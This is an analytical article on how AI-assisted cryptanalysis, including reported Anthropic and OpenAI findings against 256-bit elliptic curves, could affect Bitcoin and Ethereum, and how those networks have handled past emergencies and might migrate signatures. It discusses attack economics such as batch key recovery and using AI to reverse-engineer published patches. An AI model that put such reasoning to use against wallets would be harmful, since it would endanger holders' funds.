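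Factoring results have even less bearing on wallets, because neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses RSA to authorise payments. The best factoring methods also rely on finding many numbers that split into small primes, and nobody has found a useful equivalent for points on a curve like secp256k1. This is why cryptographers rate a 256-bit curve as stronger than 2048-bit RSA, even though its keys are an eighth as long.

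### Hash functions and proof of work

Buterin was referring to hashes when he said "tiny", so the most relevant results are about ciphers and hash functions. Both scramble data through many repeated rounds.

Anthropic's second main result was an attack on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it worked only on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds. The attacker would also have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Mythos found attacks that can actually be run against 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA and 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. It improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic reported no progress against SHA-256 or Keccak-256.

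Cryptography Engineering compares designing such ciphers to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. More intelligence may not help much in untangling a cipher made messy on purpose. If AI did make progress, designers could also use it to strengthen the ciphers.

A partial weakness could still hurt Bitcoin. If a miner with 10% of the machines secretly found a way to search ten times faster, that miner would have about 53% of the effective computing power, enough to reverse their own payments. Smaller shortcuts are less serious. In 2016 researchers published one called AsicBoost that saved miners about 20% of the work, and Bitcoin survived it. If every miner can adopt a shortcut, the clients raise the difficulty.

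Nothing published by early December brings AI close to a tenfold shortcut in SHA-256. For hashes and proof of work, "tiny" still looks like a reasonable estimate, though perhaps not for a forecast spanning decades.

### October: "bunker mode"

Buterin became more cautious in public about signatures. In October he warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. He also backed Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake's call for "bunker mode", an orderly move of funds to addresses whose public keys are not exposed.

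Most Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends. The transaction then has to include the key itself, because clients need it to check the signature. Wallets usually send the change from a payment to a new address, which soon leaves the exposed key controlling no coins.

Ethereum addresses are hashes too, but people tend to keep one Ethereum account for years. Anyone can work out the account's public key from the signature on its first outgoing payment, and the rest of the money stays in the same account. Nearly every active Ethereum user therefore has an exposed public key.

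To enter bunker mode, an owner creates a new key, sends the money to its address and then leaves it there. This could help a lot against a real but slow attack. The illustrative machine that needs seven months to find a key could eventually empty an exposed address, but to empty a hidden one, it would have to find the key between a transaction's broadcast and its confirmation. That would require a machine 30,000 times as fast to finish in ten minutes on Bitcoin, and about 1.5 million times as fast to finish in one 12-second slot on Ethereum.

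The move has to be orderly because blockchains have limited capacity. Bitcoin confirms roughly half a million transactions a day, so one transfer from each of 50 million addresses would take more than three months to process. People whose public keys are already hidden are better off not moving, since a transfer would expose the old key for a few minutes and gain them nothing.

Some funds cannot be hidden. Owners who have died or lost their keys will not move their coins. An exchange can keep its reserves at fresh addresses, but it has to sign constantly from the wallet it uses for daily withdrawals. Ethereum's validators are even harder to protect, and bunker mode does not help them. Each validator signs a vote about every six and a half minutes, and the network has to know the validators' public keys to count the votes. Someone who recovered enough of their private keys could cast contradictory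 votes in their names, and the protocol would destroy their deposits.

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* reported on 1 December that Drake now saw a window of risk from 2027 to 2028, when AI-assisted mathematics might let ordinary computers attack Bitcoin and Ethereum. Ethereum aims to have its planned defences ready by the middle of 2028. If an attack came in that window, with every month equally likely, there would be a 75% chance of it coming before the defences were ready. Drake's window is a judgment, though, and the coverage gives no calculation behind it.

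### December: a reported weakness in elliptic curves

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for the government's most sensitive systems, urged the operators of those systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. One reason it gave, in a statement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA did not name the affected systems.

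The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded from this that 256-bit curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256, the curve most widely used on the web, and the popular Curve25519. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers.

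Adam Back, a cryptographer and prominent Bitcoin developer, was unimpressed by the rumors of a break. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports his point that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015. On this view, the omission is too old to be evidence of a new, secret break.

Back's explanation does not cover the advisory's treatment of RSA. According to Valsorda, the NSA accepted 2048-bit RSA where older systems need it, although its 2015 list had required 3072 bits. By the usual estimates, 2048-bit RSA is much weaker than P-256. Both are very widely used, so the needs of older systems would justify an exception for either. The NSA made one only for RSA, which suggests that it had a specific reason to distrust P-256.

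Other evidence points the same way:

- Google announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning for websites whose certificates depend on an authority using P-256. Martin notes that Google may simply have been following the NSA's guidance.
- Mozilla had no inside information but presumed a substantial advance against at least one widely used system. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes its view that this could be an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-equipped states to valuable targets.
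- The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than its designers intended, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.
- The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises the report and labels it a rumour.

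The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there had been a discovery about algorithms in use, but saw "no immediate threat". Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' moves indicated "a practical break of P-256 today", according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

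AI has probably weakened at least one important elliptic curve, but only a few people know by how much. They could demonstrate an attack without revealing the method by recovering the private key for a public challenge, but only if the attack takes little enough computation to run.

### Does it affect secp256k1?

secp256k1 is a different curve from P-256. Its equation is *y*² = *x*³ + 7, while P-256 has an additional term and a long constant whose origin the NSA never fully explained. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of P-256 might leave Bitcoin and Ethereum untouched. An industry group, the Bitcoin Security Consortium, said that there was no public attack, according to 채 (2026), in *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선*.

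But if Valsorda is right that Curve25519 is also affected, the weakness probably isn't peculiar to P-256. The two curves have different designers, equations and underlying primes. They mainly have their size in common, and secp256k1 is the same size. The larger P-384 starts from 192 bits of security, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it for now. Schneier's source mentioned only P-256. Whether the discovery extends to Curve25519 is probably the most important unanswered question for bitcoin owners.

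Ethereum's validators sign with another curve, BLS12-381, using pairing-based cryptography. The NSA listed pairing-based cryptography among the things to look for. Valsorda notes that this curve also offers about 256 bits' worth of keys, despite its name.

A "narrow" threat could be worse for cryptocurrencies than for the web. If finding one key cost $100 million, few criminals would pay that to impersonate a website, but a state under sanctions might pay it to rob a wallet that holds $1 billion and has an exposed key. Bitcoin's oldest coins are less attractive targets, because many of them sit in lots of 50, each under its own key and worth about $2.4 million in early December. However, attacking many keys together would lower the cost per key. With the collision method, finding 10,000 keys on one curve takes only about 100 times the work of finding one, because the points calculated for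 earlier keys help with later ones.

CoinDesk, as quoted by Tsai, reported that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address within hours of the US warning. The owners were probably trying to protect their coins. But a thief who had found the keys would also produce valid signatures, so the ledger alone can't rule out theft.

Investors were already nervous by 3 December, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin was at a two-year low. The following weekend it fell to $40,806, then recovered to about $47,500, according to EconoTimes. The low was within about $800 of half bitcoin's price when Shapira made his forecast. The warning may well have contributed to the fall, but bitcoin had been falling since at least October, when there was no public news of a flaw in elliptic curves.

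### Did Buterin change his mind?

Buterin's first public response in December was to complain about how officials and companies had communicated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, dates this to the evening of the NSA's advisory. Later that evening, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, an internet company, warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" but declined to give details. Buterin had a good case, because holders need to know whether secp256k1 is affected and how fast the attack is before deciding whether to move coins. But the companies also had a reason to say little, since a precise description might help others find the attack. In July, Anthropic had raised the question of what researchers should do if an AI broke a system in real use, and by December nobody had agreed on an answer.

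On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reported that Buterin thought it unlikely that AI would completely break existing algorithms, but expected some systems to need longer keys, which would slow them down. He doubted that every theoretical advance would matter in practice, because a more complicated algorithm can lose its advantage if each step takes too long. He has also described a severe cryptographic event as a one-time disruption after which defences settle at a higher level. An earlier EconoTimes report said he had warned of a risk to validators' signatures from nation states.

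There is a good argument that Buterin has been consistent. His September estimate of "tiny" referred to hash functions and proof of work, while the October warning was about signatures. Bunker mode depends on that estimate because it uses a hash to hide the public key, so his advice to use it suggests he still trusts hash functions. He had also said from the start that the transition would be the hard part.

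One reason to think Buterin changed his mind is that he was answering Shapira's forecast about Bitcoin's security as a whole, so a reader would naturally take "tiny" as reassurance about the mathematics as a whole. The attack on HAWK was already public, and so was the argument that public-key systems are more exposed to AI than ciphers are. Either Buterin was already seriously worried about signatures in September and left out the most important exception to his claim, or he had become more worried by October. The change would be larger under iProUP's looser wording, in which he spoke of cryptographic functions "such as" hashes.

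The evidence suggests that Buterin kept his view of hashes but became more concerned about signatures. His September estimate has held up so far, but it was narrower than it sounded and did not clearly cover signatures, where the trouble arose. Even if his December claim that complete breaks are unlikely is true, holders could still be at risk. An attack that cut the security of secp256k1 from 128 bits to 70 would fall far short of a complete break, but a state could probably afford to use it.

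His remedy, longer keys, also works better for some systems than for others. His December remarks were mostly about lattices, where designers can raise security by choosing larger parameters. He had reason to discuss them, because on 30 November Anthropic had published an algorithm that would in theory let quantum computers attack the two main lattice standards faster. The algorithm offers an advantage only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, but in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind both standards.

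Keys on secp256k1 cannot be lengthened because the curve fixes their size. Bitcoin would have to adopt a different signature scheme, and the alternatives have much larger signatures. A Bitcoin signature takes about 64 to 72 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main lattice-based standard, takes 2,420. Signatures built only from hash functions would avoid both curves and lattices and rely on the mathematics Buterin trusts most, but those in the general-purpose standard, SLH-DSA, take at least 7,856 bytes. Other standardised hash-based schemes have shorter signatures, but a wallet using one must track which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one could let a thief forge signatures. Any of these schemes would leave room for far fewer payments in a block unless the network's users also agreed to increase the block size.

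## Repairing a blockchain: what past emergencies show about the transition

Buterin expected Bitcoin to cope with problems that need no social consensus, but gave no assurance about those that do. Bitcoin and Ethereum have both made urgent repairs and had long disputes over their rules, so their history gives some idea of whether he was right to separate the two kinds of problem.

### Three emergencies that Bitcoin fixed quickly

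On 15 August 2010 somebody created more than 184 billion bitcoins, nearly 9,000 times the number that should ever exist. Clients stored amounts as 64-bit whole numbers, which wrap round to negative values when they get too large. The transaction spent half a bitcoin and paid out two sums of about 92.2 billion. Each sum passed the check because it was positive, but their total wrapped round to about −0.01, so the transaction appeared to pay out less than it took in. Clients credited the miner with the 0.51 bitcoin difference as a fee.

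The developer Jeff Garzik noticed the block at about 18:08 UTC, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010). Nakamoto published a corrected client within five hours. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* describes the fix as a soft fork, so outdated clients would switch to the corrected chain once it had the most work. The corrected chain overtook the bad one 53 blocks later, less than 19 hours after Garzik's post.

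The false coins vanished, and so did the abandoned chain's mining rewards of roughly 2,600 bitcoins, worth perhaps $200 at the time. At today's smaller reward, 53 blocks would produce about 166 new bitcoins, worth almost $8 million in early December 2026, and miners might object more strongly to losing them.

A software incompatibility, not an attacker, caused the Bitcoin emergency of March 2013. Version 0.8 of the client used a new database, while the database in older versions could handle only a limited number of changes at once. When a miner produced a block with an unusually large number of inputs, version 0.8 accepted it and some older clients rejected it. Andresen (2013) estimated in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that about 60% of the mining power was on the new version's chain, so the split would not resolve on its own.

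Developers decided in an online chat to return to the older chain, even though most of the mining power was on the other one. Two large pools, BTC Guild and Slush, gave up a significant amount of money by going back to the old software. LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50* puts the length of the split at nearly eight hours. Andresen recorded one large double spend, by someone testing whether it was possible. The permanent fix took five months, until a block on 16 August cut off the clients whose owners had still not updated. Narayanan (2015), in *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, argued that centralised decision-making had resolved the split.

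The 2018 bug could have done the most damage. Developers had removed a check that no transaction spends the same coins twice, in order to speed up validation. From version 0.15 onwards, a miner could have exploited the missing check to create bitcoin. Bitcoin Magazine (2018) traced the change to a release of March 2017, so the faulty code had been public for about 18 months when the bug was found.

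Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives the timeline. At 14:57 UTC on 17 September, an anonymous person reported a way to crash clients. Less than three hours later, the developer Matt Corallo realised that the same fault allowed counterfeiting. The Slush pool had installed a fix by 20:48, about an hour before the developers published it. The developers publicly described it as a fix for a crash and withheld the fact that counterfeiting was possible. They released finished versions for ordinary users the next evening, and by 20 September miners with more than half of the mining power had probably upgraded.

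Nobody lost any coins to the bug. Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144* reports that attackers never exploited it on Bitcoin's main network, although somebody exploited it on the test network after the details became public.

These cases suggest that Buterin draws his line in slightly the wrong place. The 2010 repair changed the rules and discarded part of the ledger, and the 2013 repair settled which of two ledgers counted. Both therefore needed social consensus, and got it within hours because hardly anyone preferred the alternative. How hard a repair is seems to depend on whether it leaves some group worse off and able to resist.

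### Two changes that people fought over

In spring 2016 investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, a smart contract meant to act as an investment fund. On 17 June a thief used re-entrancy to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The contract's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks.

On the day of the theft, Buterin proposed a soft fork to freeze the stolen ether. Miners were preparing to adopt it when researchers pointed out, on 28 June, that attackers could use the new rule to overload the network. Developers dropped the soft fork and wrote a hard fork instead. Most of the network adopted the hard fork on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and it moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it.

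Investors got nearly all of their money back, but a minority thought nobody should rewrite the results of a contract and continued under the old rules. Their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, has attracted far less mining power than Ethereum had, and attackers reversed payments on it in 2019 and 2020.

Bitcoin's dispute was over SegWit, a soft fork that the developer Pieter Wuille presented in December 2015. It moved signatures into a separate part of each block, which fixed a flaw in how clients identified transactions and made room for more payments. Opponents wanted a hard fork to allow larger blocks. The code was ready in October 2016, but SegWit would take effect only if 95% of blocks signalled support. For months, only about a third did.

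Some users then announced that from 1 August 2017 their clients would reject blocks from miners who did not support SegWit. This threatened to split the network, and in July the miners agreed to support SegWit. Its opponents started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash, on 1 August. SegWit took effect on 24 August, 20 months after Wuille presented it.

Both networks had programmers who could write the change. Ethereum settled its dispute in 33 days because further delay would have let the thief keep the stolen funds. Bitcoin's dispute over SegWit dragged on until some users set a deadline. A contested repair can therefore be fairly quick if everyone knows the deadline, but when a weakness in cryptography is secret, only a small group knows it.

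### Replacing Bitcoin's signatures

Before its users can stop relying on elliptic curves, Bitcoin needs a new signature scheme, rules for checking the new signatures, and a type of address that uses them. Wallets, exchanges and makers of signing devices then have to support these changes, and holders have to move their coins.

BIP-360, which would supply the address type, entered the official collection of proposals in February 2026. Atlas21's *BIP 360 introduces P2MR to strengthen security against quantum threats* (2026) notes that inclusion does not imply endorsement or future activation. The same month, Heilman (2026), who co-wrote the proposal, called a break in Bitcoin's signatures extremely unlikely within one to five years, but named an AI-driven mathematical breakthrough as a particular concern. Anthropic reportedly found the weakness in elliptic curves eight months later.

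The US government's warning of 2 December led nine Bitcoin developers, including Wuille and Corallo, to make quantum-resistant signatures their top priority a day later. They promised in Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues' *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026) to draft proposals for all the rule changes by the end of January 2027. They signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026) reports that the Bitcoin Security Consortium will fund, review and test the proposals.

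Drafting an upgrade takes less time than getting it activated. Taproot, Bitcoin's last major upgrade, met almost no opposition but took 22 months to go from numbered drafts in January 2020 to activation in November 2021. If the new proposals moved at the pace of SegWit or Taproot, they would take effect between September and November 2028. That is near the end of the 2027–28 window in which Drake sees a risk of attack, and holders could not start moving their coins until then.

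An emergency should speed up the transition, but the proposals also raise much the same question about block capacity that divided Bitcoin users in 2017. A simple Bitcoin payment takes up about 560 of the 4 million units of space in a block, so a block can hold roughly 7,000 of them. An ML-DSA signature and its public key take up about 3,700 bytes, which would increase the payment to about 4,200 units and reduce the number that fit in a block to fewer than 1,000. To restore the lost capacity, users would have to allow larger blocks or count signatures as taking up less space. *Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrencies* lists the space for signatures among the historically divisive parts of the upgrade, along with the length of the migration and what happens to coins that miss it.

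Designers can reduce the burden of the transition. *OP_CHECKSHRINCS*, from the Bitcoin software company Blockstream, describes an address with two ways to spend. The owner uses a small signature for now and keeps the quantum-resistant one hidden until it is needed. Blockstream says the upgrade could still fail, for example if blocks fill up, signatures are too slow to make or check, the new cryptography turns out to be weak, or nobody adopts it.

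### Coins that nobody moves

An owner who switches to new signatures can still lose money if other people's coins are stolen. Wuille (2026) raised this objection to letting users choose their own cryptography in *The limitations of cryptographic agility in Bitcoin*. If a thief took and sold a few million old coins, the price would also fall for owners who had switched.

According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026), about 1.1 million coins are associated with Nakamoto, all at old addresses that show their public keys. They were worth more than $50 billion in early December. The same outlet has estimated that 6.9 million bitcoins, about a third of all bitcoins, are at addresses with exposed keys. Many of their owners could still move them. Some owners who had seemed permanently inactive did so on 3 December, when 27 transactions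 moved 1,350 bitcoins that miners had earned before 2011. The ledger can't show which of the remaining owners have died, lost their keys or chosen to keep their coins where they are.

| Rule for coins left at old addresses | If somebody breaks the curve | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | The first person to recover a key takes the coins | Holders who fear a flood of stolen coins |
| Old signatures stop working on an announced date | Nobody can steal the coins, and late owners cannot spend them | Holders who see this as confiscation |
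| Clients accept only one old-style spend per block | A thief would need at least five months to take the Nakamoto coins, which are in about 22,000 lots | Both groups, and living owners who would have to queue |

BIP-361 is based on the second option. Its main author, the Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp, set it out in *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (2025). His draft would forbid payments to old addresses about three years after the new type becomes available, and reject old signatures two years later. The deliberate threat of losing access gives every owner a personal reason to move their coins in time.

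In the public review of the text, *BIP draft* (2025), one commenter objected almost immediately, calling forced movement of coins "a non-starter" and arguing that one person's wish for safety places no duty on anyone else. Lopp replied that nobody can be forced to accept coins from vulnerable signatures either. Both statements are true, so neither settles the matter. In December 2026 Michael Saylor, whose company holds a very large amount of bitcoin, rejected a freeze, as Prior (2026) reported in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*.

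Freezing coins by rejecting old signatures would take only a soft fork, but it is probably the most divisive change anyone has proposed for Bitcoin. Reversing the freeze later would take a hard fork, so any method for late owners to prove their claim should be ready before the freeze begins.

The schedule is also a problem. If the new addresses arrived in late 2028, Lopp's draft would let old signatures work until late 2033. That is not unusually slow. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US government gave its own agencies until 2031 to replace signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. But both timetables were drawn up for the quantum threat, and an attack using ordinary computers could come much sooner. EconoTimes' *Four Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Pools Produce Blocks With Quantum Tests* (2026) reports that as of 8 December Bitcoin had adopted no rule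 for long-inactive coins, although four large pools had mined blocks containing experimental quantum-safe transactions.

### Ethereum's roadmap and its unchangeable contracts

Ethereum's users are more accustomed to changing the rules. Its developers carried out two hard forks in 2025, and few people objected to either. Ethereum's August 2026 roadmap covers quantum resistance and verified software, and EconoTimes reports a mid-2028 target for the upgrades that protect against quantum computers and AI.

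Thousands of validators' current signatures can be combined into one short signature, but hash-based signatures cannot be combined in this way. If 30,000 validators vote in a slot and each signature takes 3 kilobytes, clients would have to transmit 90 megabytes of signatures every 12 seconds. Ethereum researchers favour replacing these signatures with a single STARK certificate showing that all of them have been checked. A bug in the STARK software could then let someone forge validators' votes, so making the new signatures safe includes proving that software correct.

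Ethereum has a mixed record of meeting deadlines. Its developers had planned the move to proof of stake since the network launched in 2015, and they completed it in September 2022.

Some contracts would remain vulnerable even if Ethereum upgraded in time. Many token contracts let an owner approve a transfer by signing a message, and the contract checks the elliptic-curve signature. If nobody can alter the contract, it will keep accepting these signatures after Ethereum offers its users a safer kind. A thief who recovered an owner's old key could then approve a transfer of the owner's tokens. Developers could disable the old check across the network, but that would break every contract that relies on it.

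If an unchangeable contract has a flaw, the choices are to get the money out before a thief does or to change the ledger. Ethereum has not changed its ledger to recover lost funds since The DAO. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that several hundred wallets depended on, which locked up about 514,000 ether. An April 2018 proposal to restore the ether would have taken nothing from anyone, but it failed to win enough support, partly because people feared the precedent, and the ether is still locked. After the Bybit theft of 2025, developers dismissed calls to reverse it. By then the thief was already moving the money, and thousands of unrelated transactions had followed.

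Contracts that nobody can change therefore fall on the bad side of Buterin's distinction, and their users should not count on the network agreeing to rescue them.

### Ellis: computing power against committees

In April, the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis made the general case for pessimism in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026). Ellis argues that only computing power and creativity limit how fast attackers can adopt AI. If 997 of an attacker's 1,000 attempts fail, the other three are still a success. Defenders need approvals, budgets and tests, and one bad update can stop a company's payroll or a hospital's computers. An attacker can release an AI agent into a large company's network, but the company is unlikely to let its own agent rewrite the firewall unsupervised. Ellis concludes that defence will not catch up on its current course.

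He was writing about companies and governments, and some of what he describes has no equivalent in Bitcoin. Bitcoin clients run on ordinary computers whose owners can update them in minutes, and the main code is all public. But Bitcoin's decision-making is in one way worse than that of any committee he mentions, because nobody has the authority to end the discussion. AI can draft a new signature scheme, test it and help prove the code correct, but it can't make holders agree on what to do about Nakamoto's coins.

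People who must agree on a repair do not have to keep pace with an attacker if they decide on it beforehand. Blockstream's hidden-signature design lets holders do the slow work of moving once, after which they can respond to a break without asking anyone. Bitcoin developers have discussed a rule, agreed in advance, that would switch off old signatures automatically once somebody proves that they can break the elliptic curve behind them, for instance by spending from a special address whose private key nobody could otherwise know. Even if agreeing on the rule took a year, it would take effect within one block of that proof. An attacker might prefer to rob other addresses quietly, so somebody would have to offer a very large reward for spending from the special one.

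Preparation also helps because an attacker has to find a new weakness each time, while a repair protects every holder who adopts it. In the three Bitcoin emergencies, for example, a handful of people and a few mining pools protected the whole network. This argument is weaker for problems nobody anticipated, and preparing requires people to settle a bitter dispute before they are sure they need to.

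### How far the old cases apply to AI

Bitcoin's three successful repairs out of three are weaker evidence than they seem. If it had only a 37% chance of handling each such emergency well, there would still be about a 5% chance of it handling all three well. These cases also come from a network that survived. A currency that mishandled its first emergency would probably have disappeared, and few people would now study it.

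Bitcoin was also lucky that none of these emergencies involved a patient thief, so they don't show how it would handle one. Whoever exploited the 2010 bug created so much bitcoin that anyone reading the ledger would notice, while a modest sum might have gone unseen for weeks. The 2013 split was an accident, and the person who found the 2018 bug reported it.

AI would make the method used in 2018 much riskier. The developers published a fix from which the whole bug could be worked out, and relied on nobody doing so before miners upgraded. An outsider who had independently discovered the counterfeiting bug reported it about 70 hours after the fix appeared. An AI tool like the one that found the Coldcard fault might compare the old and new code in minutes. The attacker would still have to mine a block, which takes time or money. Developers could get the fix to most of the mining power before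 publishing anything, as they began to do with Slush, but they would have to trust more people to keep the bug secret.

Signatures are different because updating the pools does not protect anyone whose key is exposed. The useful measure is the time defenders have between the first discovery and the first attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found weaknesses independently. If that is true and the reported dates are right, Anthropic was only about a month ahead. OpenAI's search may have been easier if its researchers had a hint that there was something to find, but everyone has had that hint since 2 December.

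Bitcoin has been lucky again, because both companies told the government instead of stealing from wallets. In 2018, the people who could repair the client had the full report within minutes. This time, though, the nine developers designing new signatures wrote on 3 December that they had only public information about the weakness.
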